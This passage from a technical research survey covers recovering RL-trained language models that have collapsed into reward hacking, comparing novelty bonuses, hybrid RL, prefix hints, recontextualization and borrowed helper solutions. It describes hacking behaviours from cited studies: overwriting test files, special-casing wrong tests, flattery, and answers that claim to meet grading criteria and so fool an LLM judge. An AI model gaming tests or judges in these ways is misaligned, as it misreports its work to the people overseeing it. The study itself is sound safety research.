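where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The value is low if earlier responses had similar features. If every response had a feature of its own, the value would be $1/(\lambda + N)$, so elliptical bonuses generalise counts. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, point out the link to linear regression: if a learner predicts reward as a weighted sum of features, this quantity bounds its error on the new response. If the reward really is such a sum and there is no noise, $d$ responses with linearly independent features reveal the reward of every other response, including those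 the policy never produces. With ten features, ten well-chosen responses are enough, whatever $p$ is.

Methods for language models usually build optimism into the reward estimate. As *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes it, the learner looks for a reward function that fits the data but also promises a high achievable reward. This overrates uncertain responses, and so draws the policy towards them. XPO works on this principle, and its requirement for scored responses does not depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues contrast it with Online DPO, which learns from pairs of its own policy's responses and has no bonus. Even with few features, Online DPO can need on the order of

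$$\min\left\{C_{\text{seq}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

scored responses, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With the collapsed policy as reference and $\beta = 0.05$, that is about 10,000. The bonus therefore has a real advantage in theory, provided the learner can carry out XPO's difficult search for the responses that deserve it.

### Measuring novelty in a language model

Tuyls and colleagues compute a response's features by averaging the model's last-layer hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts the next token, and compressing the average to 512 numbers. During reinforcement learning, they compare each response only with the others in its group and add the elliptical bonus to its reward whether or not the verifier accepts it. On the 2024 AIME, 80 samples from the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems as 256 samples from the same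 model trained with plain GRPO. At large $k$, the model trained with plain GRPO did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, and the bonus prevented that loss.

Counting works less well for long responses. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, sorted responses into cells according to a numerical summary of each text and counted visits per cell. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts could not separate different lines of reasoning. They therefore used the policy's own surprise, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a response:

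$$B(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

This bonus is the logarithm of the response's perplexity. An entropy bonus instead depends on the whole next-token distribution, so it is the same whichever token the policy samples. For PPO, Dai and colleagues also tried using the spread of several value estimates as a bonus, and proved that in linear problems it approximates the square root of the elliptical bonus.

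Averaging surprisal over tokens can hide the difference between an honest solution and a hack after a collapse. If the policy's only uncertainty is whether to hack or to write one particular honest solution, the honest solution has a total surprisal of 9.2 and the hack almost none. Over 500 tokens, the difference in $B$ is only 0.018. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with responses of about 25,000 tokens. They averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens, which made the differences within a group 10 to 15 times larger.

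Maniparambil and colleagues also measure surprise under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard for novelty stays fixed during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning without the bonus had made the model much less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack in its reasoning. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypothesising to about 60% of its earlier level. The evidence comes from only one model. On an easier set of problems, pass@32 fell from 73% to 71%.

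The model used to measure surprisal could determine whether such a bonus favours honest solutions, although Maniparambil and colleagues do not study hacking. In the running example, the base model produces 5% honest solutions and 10% hacks, so their surprisals are 3.0 and 2.3, and the bonus barely separates them. Under the collapsed policy, the gap is 9.2. If the base model had produced the hack only once in a million responses, the hack's surprisal would be 13.8, and a bonus measured against a frozen base model would keep rewarding it as novel throughout training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) allows a later checkpoint to replace the original reference model. For recovery, a frozen copy of the collapsed policy looks like the better choice.

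Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, instead keep a memory of recent accepted responses to each prompt. The bonus for a new response with embedding $z$, a vector that represents its meaning, is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{accepted}]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \text{memory}} \cos(z, z')\Big)$$

so an accepted response earns more the less it resembles its nearest match. The table gives results for bonuses added to the reward:

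| Bonus | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (Dai and colleagues) | Mean accuracy, four mathematics benchmarks | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Distance from stored responses (Hu, Jia and colleagues) | Pass@16, six mathematics benchmarks | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| Surprise under a frozen model (Maniparambil and colleagues) | Pass@32, hard mathematics problems | 29% | 36% |

These gains come from policies that already produced varied correct solutions. None of the experiments started from a policy that had collapsed into hacking.

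### A bonus in the reward has to wait for a sample

With the loophole closed, only one in 1,250 groups of eight responses from the collapsed policy contains an honest solution. In that group, the honest solution has an advantage of +2.65, and the ExTra bonus at its default weight adds at most 1, making the update at most about 38% larger. The other 1,249 groups contain only rejected hacks, so a bonus given only to accepted responses is zero there and doesn't make updates toward honest solutions more frequent.

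A bonus given to all responses does affect training in those 1,249 groups, because it favours the most unusual of the eight hacks. It can therefore move the policy away from its usual hack before any honest solution appears. This might raise $p$ through shared parameters, but the bonus favours any unfamiliar text, most of which does not solve the task.

A reward bonus has a clearer use when the loophole is open. Suppose the verifier accepts seven identical hacks and one honest solution. Plain GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, but a novelty bonus separates the honest solution from the hacks. If the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the honest solution gets +2.65 and each hack gets −0.38, the same as if the loophole were closed. The weight of the bonus makes no difference, because the division cancels it. But the division also turns trivial differences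 among eight hacks into full-sized advantages, and groups containing only hacks are far more common. Hu, Jia and colleagues avoid this by adding the bonus after the division, so its weight still controls how much it affects the advantage.

### Changing what the policy samples

A bonus that acts on sampling can bring honest solutions into the training data sooner. Tuyls and colleagues test the mildest form, which draws a large pool of responses and uses the elliptical bonus to choose a few varied ones for the verifier. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved efficiency, measured in verifier calls, by more than 50% on three mathematical tasks and one programming task. On protein design, it reduced the average number of candidates to check from 240 to 7, though the experiment used computer predictions in place of the laboratory work that a real check requires.

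For the collapsed policy, a pool of 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing an honest solution. If that solution's hidden states stand out, the selection could put it among the first few candidates, which would reduce the number of audits much as SpannerSampling does in theory. The number of draws would stay the same, as Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge. The method also depends on the model's representations, and the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also removed the benefit, perhaps because incoherent answers look novel.

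They also tried steering generation by adding a bonus to the logit of every candidate token. This raises $p$ by an amount that depends on where the collapse happened. Suppose the bonus for the honest continuation exceeds the bonus for the hack by 2. If the choice between them depends on a single token, $p$ rises from 0.01% to only 0.07%. If the difficulty is spread equally over 14 tokens, the same bonus at each of them raises $p$ to 19%. Other unfamiliar tokens also get a bonus, so a real policy would produce more nonsense too. On the 200 hardest MATH problems that a stronger model could solve, steering did worse than ordinary sampling when there were few responses per problem, and better only beyond about 500 to 640.

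ExTra also changes sampling by restarting from partial responses when a whole group fails. Suppose one opening in 500 leads to an honest solution 5% of the time and the others never do. The overall success rate is then 0.01%, but restarting from the right opening reduces the expected number of attempts from 10,000 to 20. Hu, Jia and colleagues choose the opening that the model wrote with the least uncertainty. In a test on 600 openings, lower uncertainty went with higher success, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

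That rule could backfire after a collapse, because the opening the policy writes most confidently is likely to be the start of a hack. The update also trains the policy only on the newly written part of the response. If the policy goes wrong in its opening, it would learn to finish honest solutions without learning to start them. Both points are inferences, since the paper's experiments used ordinary mathematics training.

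### Limiting how far a model can game the bonus

A bonus adds a second reward that a model can exploit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded mathematical responses for differing from the rest of their group. When wrong responses could also receive the bonus, the model wrote longer and longer answers, which made them look more diverse, and its accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty limited the length but did not restore the accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct responses, known as a correctness gate, solved both problems.

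Tuyls and colleagues succeeded without a gate, which suggests that not every bonus needs one. Their features are averages over tokens, so a response doesn't earn a larger bonus just for being longer, and the bonus cannot exceed 1.

Most designs also limit the size of the bonus. Dai and colleagues use

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ caps it at a fraction of the original reward, and $\omega_t$ shrinks during training. If rejected answers earn exactly 0, the cap is 0 for them, so the formula acts as a correctness gate. The decay mattered a great deal. Average accuracy was 50.6% when the bonus stayed strong early on and then dropped abruptly, but 48.2% with a constant weight, the same as without a bonus. For ExTra, raising the weight of the bonus from 1 to 5 lowered average pass@1 from 52.0% to 41.6%.

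*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* gives a bonus for rare final answers, which a model could earn by writing a strange answer after ordinary reasoning. To prevent this, the update changes the probability of the reasoning but not that of the final answer. This design would offer little protection against a hack that copies a leaked answer, because the copy and an honest derivation end in the same answer and earn the same bonus.

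Some researchers try to design bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states that two common bonuses for game-like tasks are not guaranteed to do this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that guarantees it for their bonus, which is based on changes in diversity as the response grows. But by their own derivation, those changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, apart from a discount factor. The more unusual of two accepted responses therefore still earns more, which changes the best policy.

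### A correctness gate also admits hacks

A gated bonus goes only to responses that the verifier marks correct. If the loophole is open, a novel hack would earn the bonus just as a novel honest solution would. This is an inference, because the experiments with gated bonuses did not include a known loophole.

Studies of imperfect verifiers make the risk plausible. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately weakened verifiers and also scored every response with an exact one. In every replication run, training on a verifier that erred towards acceptance led to lower true reward than training on the exact one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model as verifier that agreed with a panel of reference judges 92% of the time. Even so, 15–21% of what it newly credited during training on medical questions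 was incorrect, as was 19–28% on science questions. A novelty bonus given only to responses that this verifier accepts would still reward some of these errors.

Hacks may also be easier to vary than honest solutions. A program that overwrites its tests can contain almost any wrong function and still pass, whereas an honest program has to work. A bonus for variety could therefore teach the policy many versions of one hack.

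### A hundred hacks and two honest solutions

Suppose the collapsed policy produces 100 distinct hacks, each about 1% of the time, and two distinct honest solutions, each 0.005% of the time. The loophole is open, so the verifier accepts everything. Assume also an ideal novelty measure, which treats two versions of the same solution as identical and different solutions as completely different. Hu, Jia and colleagues prove that with such a measure and a memory of every accepted solution found so far, their bonus is 1 for a new solution and 0 for a repeat.

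Their actual memory holds the six most recent accepted responses, and they also compare each response with the five others in its group. A hack matches none of those 11 about 90% of the time. Over 10,000 draws, the bonuses come to:

| Distinct hacks | Memory | Full bonuses to hacks | Full bonuses to honest solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recent responses | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | Every accepted solution | 100 | 1 |
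| 100 | Recent responses | about 9,000 | 1 |

A short memory works well against a single repetitive hack, because an honest solution looks new every time it appears. It fails against 100 different hacks, because they nearly always look new too. A permanent memory records all the hacks within about 520 draws, after which only an honest solution can still earn a bonus. Novelty is therefore useful for choosing what to audit, but each honest solution earns the bonus only once, which is probably too little to reverse a collapse.

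A perplexity-style bonus has a different limit, which depends on how many distinct hacks there are for each honest solution. Suppose each response's bonus is the negative logarithm of how often the policy produces that solution. While all 102 solutions earn full reward, the average bonus is highest when the policy spreads evenly over them. Honest solutions would then make up 2% of responses, and response coverage would improve from 10,000 to 51. The policy would still hack 98% of the time, but recovery would be far easier if the reward were repaired at that point. With 10,000 distinct hacks, however, an even spread would be only 0.02% honest, barely better than before. Reaching an even spread would also be slow, because updates still scale with a response's probability.

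### Separating exploration from optimisation

A strong bonus can damage a model in ways that do not show up in its reward. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, therefore give the bonus to a separate copy of the model, the explorer. They measure novelty by random network distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network on the model's hidden states, and its error is larger on new responses than on familiar ones. The explorer earns the bonus only on accepted responses, because without this restriction training became unstable and the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage".

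After training the explorer, they keep its shortest accepted response to each problem, up to 500 in total, and discard any that are unfinished or repetitive. A student, starting from the same model as the explorer, learns to imitate these responses and then goes through reinforcement learning without a bonus. They compared this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on Qwen3-1.7B. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

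| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the bonus in its reward | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

All the trained models used the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO's reward also pushed the model modestly below its starting level on tests of general abilities. Replacing the novelty measure with an elliptical bonus or a distance to stored responses still gave one-round averages of 48.1% and 47.4%. The placement of the bonus therefore mattered more than the choice of novelty measure.

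An explorer is useful to a developer facing a collapse because it is disposable. It can start from the base model and explore aggressively without harming the model the developer means to keep. But if it starts from the collapsed policy after a repair, it takes as long to find an honest solution as any other learner.

The method's filter needs changing if a loophole might be open, because it selects the shortest accepted response, which is dangerous when a hack can skip the work of solving the problem. On the 2024 AIME, removing the filter lowered the student's accuracy from 52.8% to 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's, so the gain depends on which responses the student imitates. The filter also makes an audit practical, since the explorer produces about 12,800 responses in a round and at most 500 are passed on, few enough to check individually before the student learns from them.

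## The case for sampling from another policy

Punjwani and Goldblum's student model improves by imitating responses that another model found. A developer can do the same without training an explorer. Honest solutions may exist in the logs of an earlier run, in textbooks or in a stronger model's output, and the collapsed policy may write some under a different prompt. Collecting them can take far less effort than drawing the 10,000 samples the collapsed policy needs to produce each one. The risk is that the policy learns something other than how to solve the task.

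### Mixing in a helper's responses

Call the other source the helper policy, $\pi_{\text{help}}$. The simplest scheme draws each training response from the helper with probability $\lambda$ and from the trained policy otherwise, so the sampling policy is a mixture:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{help}}(y \mid x)$$

In the running example, suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the helper is honest half the time. A draw from the mixture is then honest about 5% of the time, and the share of groups of eight that contain an honest solution rises from 0.08% to 34%. Other helpers give:

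| Source of a tenth of the responses | Honest share of the batch | Draws per honest solution | Groups of eight with an honest solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No helper | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Base model, honest 5% of the time | 0.51% | 196 | 4.0% |
| Helper, honest 50% of the time | 5.0% | 20 | 34% |
| Audited honest solutions | 10% | 10 | 57% |

The number of draws also equals the concentrability of a policy that produces only the mixture's honest solutions. A helper that is honest half the time therefore restores the base model's ratio of 20 by generating only a tenth of the data. However, most of the honest solutions in the batch now come from the helper. If the collapsed policy's own honest solutions look different from the helper's, they are slightly rarer than before, at one in 11,000 draws.

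Borrowing can also speed up learning after the first success. Ordinary training reinforces an honest solution only as often as the policy samples it, so recovery takes about 5,000 units of time when $p = 0.0001$. If the loophole is closed, the helper's other responses are the same hack, and the update treats borrowed responses like the policy's own, a similar calculation shows the policy reaching even odds in about 70 units. Importance weights, which correct for where a response came from, would again scale the honest solution's update by its small probability under the policy.

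Mixing in samples from another policy does little while the loophole is open, because an honest solution from that policy earns no more reward than the hacks sampled alongside it. Imitation, by contrast, raises the probability of a chosen response whatever its reward, but someone must first choose honest responses.

### What hybrid reinforcement learning guarantees

In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) analyse a learner that has a fixed dataset and can also collect its own data. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, adapts Fitted Q-Iteration. In each round it acts on its current value estimates, then refits them to the fixed dataset and the data it has collected. It needs no exploration bonus. If the estimates are accurate on both the fixed dataset and the learner's own behaviour, its policy is at least as good as any policy the dataset covers. If they are inaccurate on its own behaviour, the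 learner has reached unfamiliar situations, where it collects useful data.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy, Hy-Q needs a total of

$$n = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{C^2\, V_{\max}^2\, H^3\, d\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward, $H$ the number of steps, $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of value functions the learner considers and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The *transfer coefficient* $C$ measures how well the fixed dataset covers the optimal policy. When a whole response is one action, it is

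$$C = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}[\,r(y) - f(y)\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}\big[(r(y) - f(y))^2\big]}}$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the fixed data. The coefficient is large if some value function can be badly wrong about the optimal policy's responses and still fit the data well. It is never larger than the square root of the concentrability. With a dataset from the collapsed policy, $C^2$ can therefore reach 10,000, whereas with one from a helper that is honest half the time it is at most 2.

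The fixed data need to cover only one good policy and may also contain plenty of bad behaviour. The theorem also assumes completeness and a low *bilinear rank* $d$, which roughly means that $d$ numbers are enough to describe the errors of one value function under the behaviour that another produces. For whole responses, $d$ could be as large as the number of possible responses unless similar responses earn similar rewards. Applying the theorem to a hacking language model is a loose inference, since GRPO does not fit value functions.

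Song and colleagues also explain why good demonstrations may not be enough on their own. In their example, the fixed data cover an optimal policy but include no visits to one state, so the learner cannot determine which action is rewarded there and may still go there. Audited honest solutions similarly contain no evidence that hacks fail. Once the loophole is closed, the policy's own hacks provide that evidence.

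The learner has to keep training on the old data throughout, in an amount comparable to the new data. If it only starts with the old data and then switches to its own samples, the share of old data shrinks and the learner can forget what it learned from them. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, Hy-Q used 100,000 recorded steps and learned nearly ten times faster than random network distillation, an exploration method. Hy-Q still worked when half of the recorded steps came from random play, whereas pure imitation failed completely on that dataset.

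*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that when the fixed data do not cover a near-optimal policy, Hy-Q's bound can be much weaker than the bound for a purely online learner. A fixed dataset filled with logs from the collapsed period would lack this coverage, so a developer who used it could end up with a worse guarantee than with no dataset.

### Imitating demonstrations and old successes

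The most direct way to use a borrowed solution is to train the model to reproduce it. This can work very well for simple behaviours. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, for example, Qwen3-8B learned a film quote only after fine-tuning on examples of it.

Long reasoning is harder to borrow. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They compared several ways of using written solutions to these problems:

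| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the openings, followed by the model's own successful completions | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the openings as hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Both kinds of imitation did worse than reinforcement learning without any solutions. Full imitation also lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48% to 34%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between concise human solutions and the long reasoning a model normally writes. Training the model until it fits the human solutions closely makes it memorise them and leaves its outputs little variety for exploration. If training stops early, the model doesn't write reliably in either style.

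They also tried LUFFY, which adds a reference solution to the batch as if the model had sampled it, but could not get it to train stably on human solutions. LUFFY is the scheme closest to the mixture in the running example, so the 34% figure measures how often a learning signal would be available but does not guarantee that the model can use it.

Similarity of style alone does not solve the problem. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions from the same model they were training. When they fine-tuned on one solution per problem before reinforcement learning, pass@1 improved, but pass@64 fell after about 100 steps because the model's outputs became much less varied. Adding the old solutions to the batch during reinforcement learning, with importance weights, made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse. They suggest that a larger set of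 solutions would reduce the loss of variety but require more resources up front.

An earlier version of the work on hints, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, shows how memorisation can be mistaken for success. Imitating solutions before reinforcement learning gave the best pass@8 on the training problems, but using the solutions only as hints gave better results on new problems. A developer checking whether a collapsed policy has recovered should therefore test it on problems whose solutions it never saw.

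### Starting from part of a solution

The model can read the opening of a solution and write the rest itself, instead of imitating the solution. The update then applies only to the part the model wrote. Setlur and colleagues call their version PrefixRL. They sample from a model until it solves each problem once, cut that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and train on the three resulting problems along with the original.

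This can make successes much more common. In the earlier version of their work, Qu and colleagues defined a suitable opening as the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least 30% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, compared with 0.08% for the collapsed policy after a repair. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy often stays near zero as the opening grows, then jumps when the opening reveals a key step, such as which theorem to use. This pattern resembles that of a response whose whole difficulty lies in a single choice.

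Training on a changed set of prompts could in principle change which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues prove that it does not, provided that the openings come from correct solutions and that some policy in the class can reproduce all of those solutions exactly. For a variant based on the natural policy gradient, they also show that after $T$ rounds with $N$ completions each, the shortfall in reward is at most of order

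$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\mu$ is now the policy that reproduces the borrowed solutions. With a single honest solution, the KL divergence is 9.2 for the collapsed policy and 3.0 for the base model. The number of rounds therefore depends on the logarithm of $1/p$, as it does with exact mirror descent, but the learner no longer has to wait for a first success. In the worst case, ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples exponential in the length of the response, while PrefixRL needs only a polynomial number because it can learn the last steps first and work backwards.

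The experiments used 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the computation of the strongest alternative, imitation followed by reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the computation used to find the original solutions. Pass@1 on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, 12 points better than that alternative. Openings written by a Qwen model helped the Llama model about as much as its own did, so the model that writes the openings does not have to share the trained model's style.

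Qu and colleagues use one opening per problem as a hint and train on equal numbers of problems with and without it. The hints mattered most when the training data also contained 1,000 easier problems. In that setting, pass@1 on the hard problems was 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without them, because training without hints concentrated on problems the model could already solve. They also tested an entropy bonus, an exploration method from the same broad family as those in the previous section. It solved no more of the hard problems than plain reinforcement learning, and the model's output became increasingly random.

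None of these experiments involved a loophole. An honest opening can prevent a hack that would start at the beginning of a solution, but a hack can also come at the end. The `minSwaps` program described earlier began with an ordinary-looking function and then replaced the tests, so supplying half of an honest function would not have prevented the hack. The developer also needs successful solutions to cut into openings, and getting them takes far less sampling from the base model than from the collapsed policy. Logs from before the collapse are another source, but the developer has to audit them to separate the honest solutions from the hacks.

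### Whether the skill survives without the help

A hint is useful only if the model later solves the same problem without it. The model might learn to finish honest solutions but not to start them, as with restarts from its own partial responses.

In experiments on math problems, Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with openings and found that accuracy on the original problems still improved. With very long openings, the improvement took much longer but was measurable after 800 steps. The model did not simply repeat the openings. On one problem, over half of them mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, yet the model gradually abandoned it for another theorem that it had at first used less than 2% of the time. It made the same switch when given no opening.

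They explain the transfer by the model's shared parameters. In another test, they placed one problem and its solution before a second problem and trained the model on the second. When the two problems were related, pass@4 reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which the model was not being trained to solve. Training on the second problem without this added text reached only 18%. The added text gave no advantage when the problems were unrelated.

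Qu and colleagues' more specific explanation is that their models often restate and recheck the hint before continuing, and so practise reasoning that they could also produce without it. To test this, they changed one instruction, telling the model to continue without repeating any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them. Reward on prompts with hints can therefore rise while the ability that matters, solving problems without hints, gets worse.

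The length of the hint also matters, but the evidence conflicts. In *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, giving the first quarter of every solution was no better than giving no hint, while giving the shortest sufficient opening worked well. PrefixRL succeeded with the first 40% to 80% of a reasoning trace. This is probably because PrefixRL's traces are long and full of false starts, whereas the earlier experiment used concise finished solutions, which reveal much more in their first quarter.

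Transfer would mean that training a hacking policy to finish honest programs also makes it more likely to begin them. None of these studies tested this. The policy may instead learn to finish programs honestly when given an honest opening and to hack otherwise, especially if it earns rewards on few of the original prompts.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

The helper can be the same model with different instructions. If asking the collapsed policy not to tamper with tests raises its share of honest solutions from 0.01% to 1%, 7.7% of groups of eight samples will contain an honest solution. This requires almost nothing extra, but it fails if the policy has learned to hack regardless of the prompt.

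*Recontextualization* adds a second change of prompt. The model writes its responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and the developer then trains it on those responses paired with instructions that allow misbehaviour. For example, the model might write code when told to produce a general solution, then be trained on that code with an instruction to do anything that passes the tests. The aim is for the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. Any hack that still earns reward becomes linked to a prompt that allows it, and should be less likely to appear under ordinary prompts.

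*Inoculation prompting* is a related method that changes only the training prompt. It fine-tunes a model on a fixed dataset of examples that contain some unwanted behaviour, with a request for that behaviour added to the prompts. The model then shows less of the behaviour when the prompt doesn't request it. Recontextualization instead uses fresh responses from the model being trained, and can also improve them by discouraging misbehaviour during generation.

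According to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour without any change to the reward:

- writing chat responses that fit the scoring criteria at the expense of quality;
- writing code with special cases to pass incorrect tests;
- overwriting the evaluation function instead of solving the problem;
- flattering the user.

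In the coding experiment, GPT-4.1-mini received programming problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong, so a program could pass all three only by treating the wrong test as a special case. The researchers sampled several programs per problem and fine-tuned the model on those that passed the most tests. Ordinary training increased the number of programs that special-cased the wrong test. The best results came from sampling programs with a prompt that asked for a general solution, then training on them with a prompt that permitted anything that passed.

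In the chat experiments, the contrast between the two prompts was essential. Using one prompt for both stages increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. Reversing the order, by asking for misbehaviour during sampling and removing the request during training, was worse and produced a model that hacked even though the labels were perfect. Developers who prompt a model for varied hacks to study should therefore keep those hacks out of ordinary training data.

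Recontextualization can be a disadvantage when the reward is already good. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that relied on a lie detector. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, they measured:

| Training | Deceptive responses | Training reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Standard | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
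| Recontextualized | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

Recontextualization still improved on the starting model, but it did worse than standard training on all three measures. With a detector that caught only 70% of lies, it seemed to do much better than standard training, but the researchers later found that random prompt changes worked about as well in that experiment. The changed prompts had pushed many importance weights outside GRPO's allowed range, so those responses dropped out of the update and the model changed less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for recontextualization.

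The method may also make models somewhat worse at following instructions, since it trains them on responses that do not do what the prompt asks or permits. In the flattery experiments, scores on a standard test of instruction following were about two points lower than with ordinary training. The experiments have not established how well the method works over long runs, and they used models that had not yet collapsed, so it looks more useful for preventing a collapse while a loophole is open than for reversing one.

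### When the helper also hacks

A helper's solutions may also contain hacks, and the usual filter, which keeps only solutions that pass the visible test, does not remove them because hacks pass that test too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues applied this filter to example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples were hacks. These examples led several resistant models to hack.

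They then varied the proportion of hacks, training on 2,000 examples of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Higher proportions made three small models start hacking sooner. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every level. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the 5% data and roughly 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% data. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, even after training on the o4-mini data.

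The helper can also pass on a particular kind of hack. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost entirely by changing the test file, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number.

Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini cheated when it could not find a correct solution. If other helpers behave similarly, they will hack mostly on the hardest problems, where a developer most wants help. Even if only 1% of all borrowed solutions were hacks, the rate on those problems could be much higher. PrefixRL needs just one borrowed solution per problem, so auditing all of them is more practical than auditing every training response.

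### Style without substance, and bad advice

A model can copy the surface of good answers without learning to produce their content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this on open-ended science questions, using a language model as a judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger teacher model saw the criteria and wrote example answers, which a smaller student model imitated before reinforcement learning. By step 600, 75.2% of the student's answers contained claims about themselves, such as that they were correct or met the criteria. One answer included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and covered the full derivation, and the judge gave it a perfect score. When the researchers had the judge rescore the answers containing such claims and ignore the claims, the student's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

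The comparison method was *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of answers contained these claims, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889. The teacher saw the criteria in both cases, so the difference came from how the student learned from the teacher. The gap was smaller in the main comparison, where an independent judge had to quote supporting evidence. The scores there were 0.735 against 0.682 for a student with 3 billion parameters, and 0.829 against 0.815 for one with 7 billion.

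On-policy distillation might suit a collapsed policy because the teacher can correct the first token that leads towards a hack, without waiting for the policy to sample an honest solution. This is an inference, and it assumes that the teacher is more likely to take the honest path. A teacher given a half-written hack may well complete it.

The teacher's preferences can also be wrong in simpler ways. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks a student's initial responses by how strongly the teacher's probabilities favour them. In one setting, the responses the teacher favoured most were more often correct, but in the other, which used Qwen3-4B, they were less often correct and training collapsed. Leaving out the faulty responses restored training, and giving the student some preparatory training beforehand avoided the collapse.

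Poor hints seem to do less damage than poor teaching. When Setlur and colleagues gave the model an unrelated problem to read, it learned about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the reward still depended on what the model wrote afterwards. This protection depends on the verifier, however. While the loophole is open, the model earns full reward for a hack written after an honest opening.

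## Whether borrowed samples should be importance-weighted

A batch that contains a helper's responses is no longer a sample from the trained policy alone. The standard correction multiplies each response's update by its importance weight, which is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For a collapsed policy, exact weights cancel the faster recovery that a helper's responses would otherwise bring, so whether they are used largely determines whether borrowing helps.

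### The importance-weighted gradient

For a single prompt, the gradient of expected reward is an average over the policy's own responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y)$ turns it into an average over the sampling policy's responses:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

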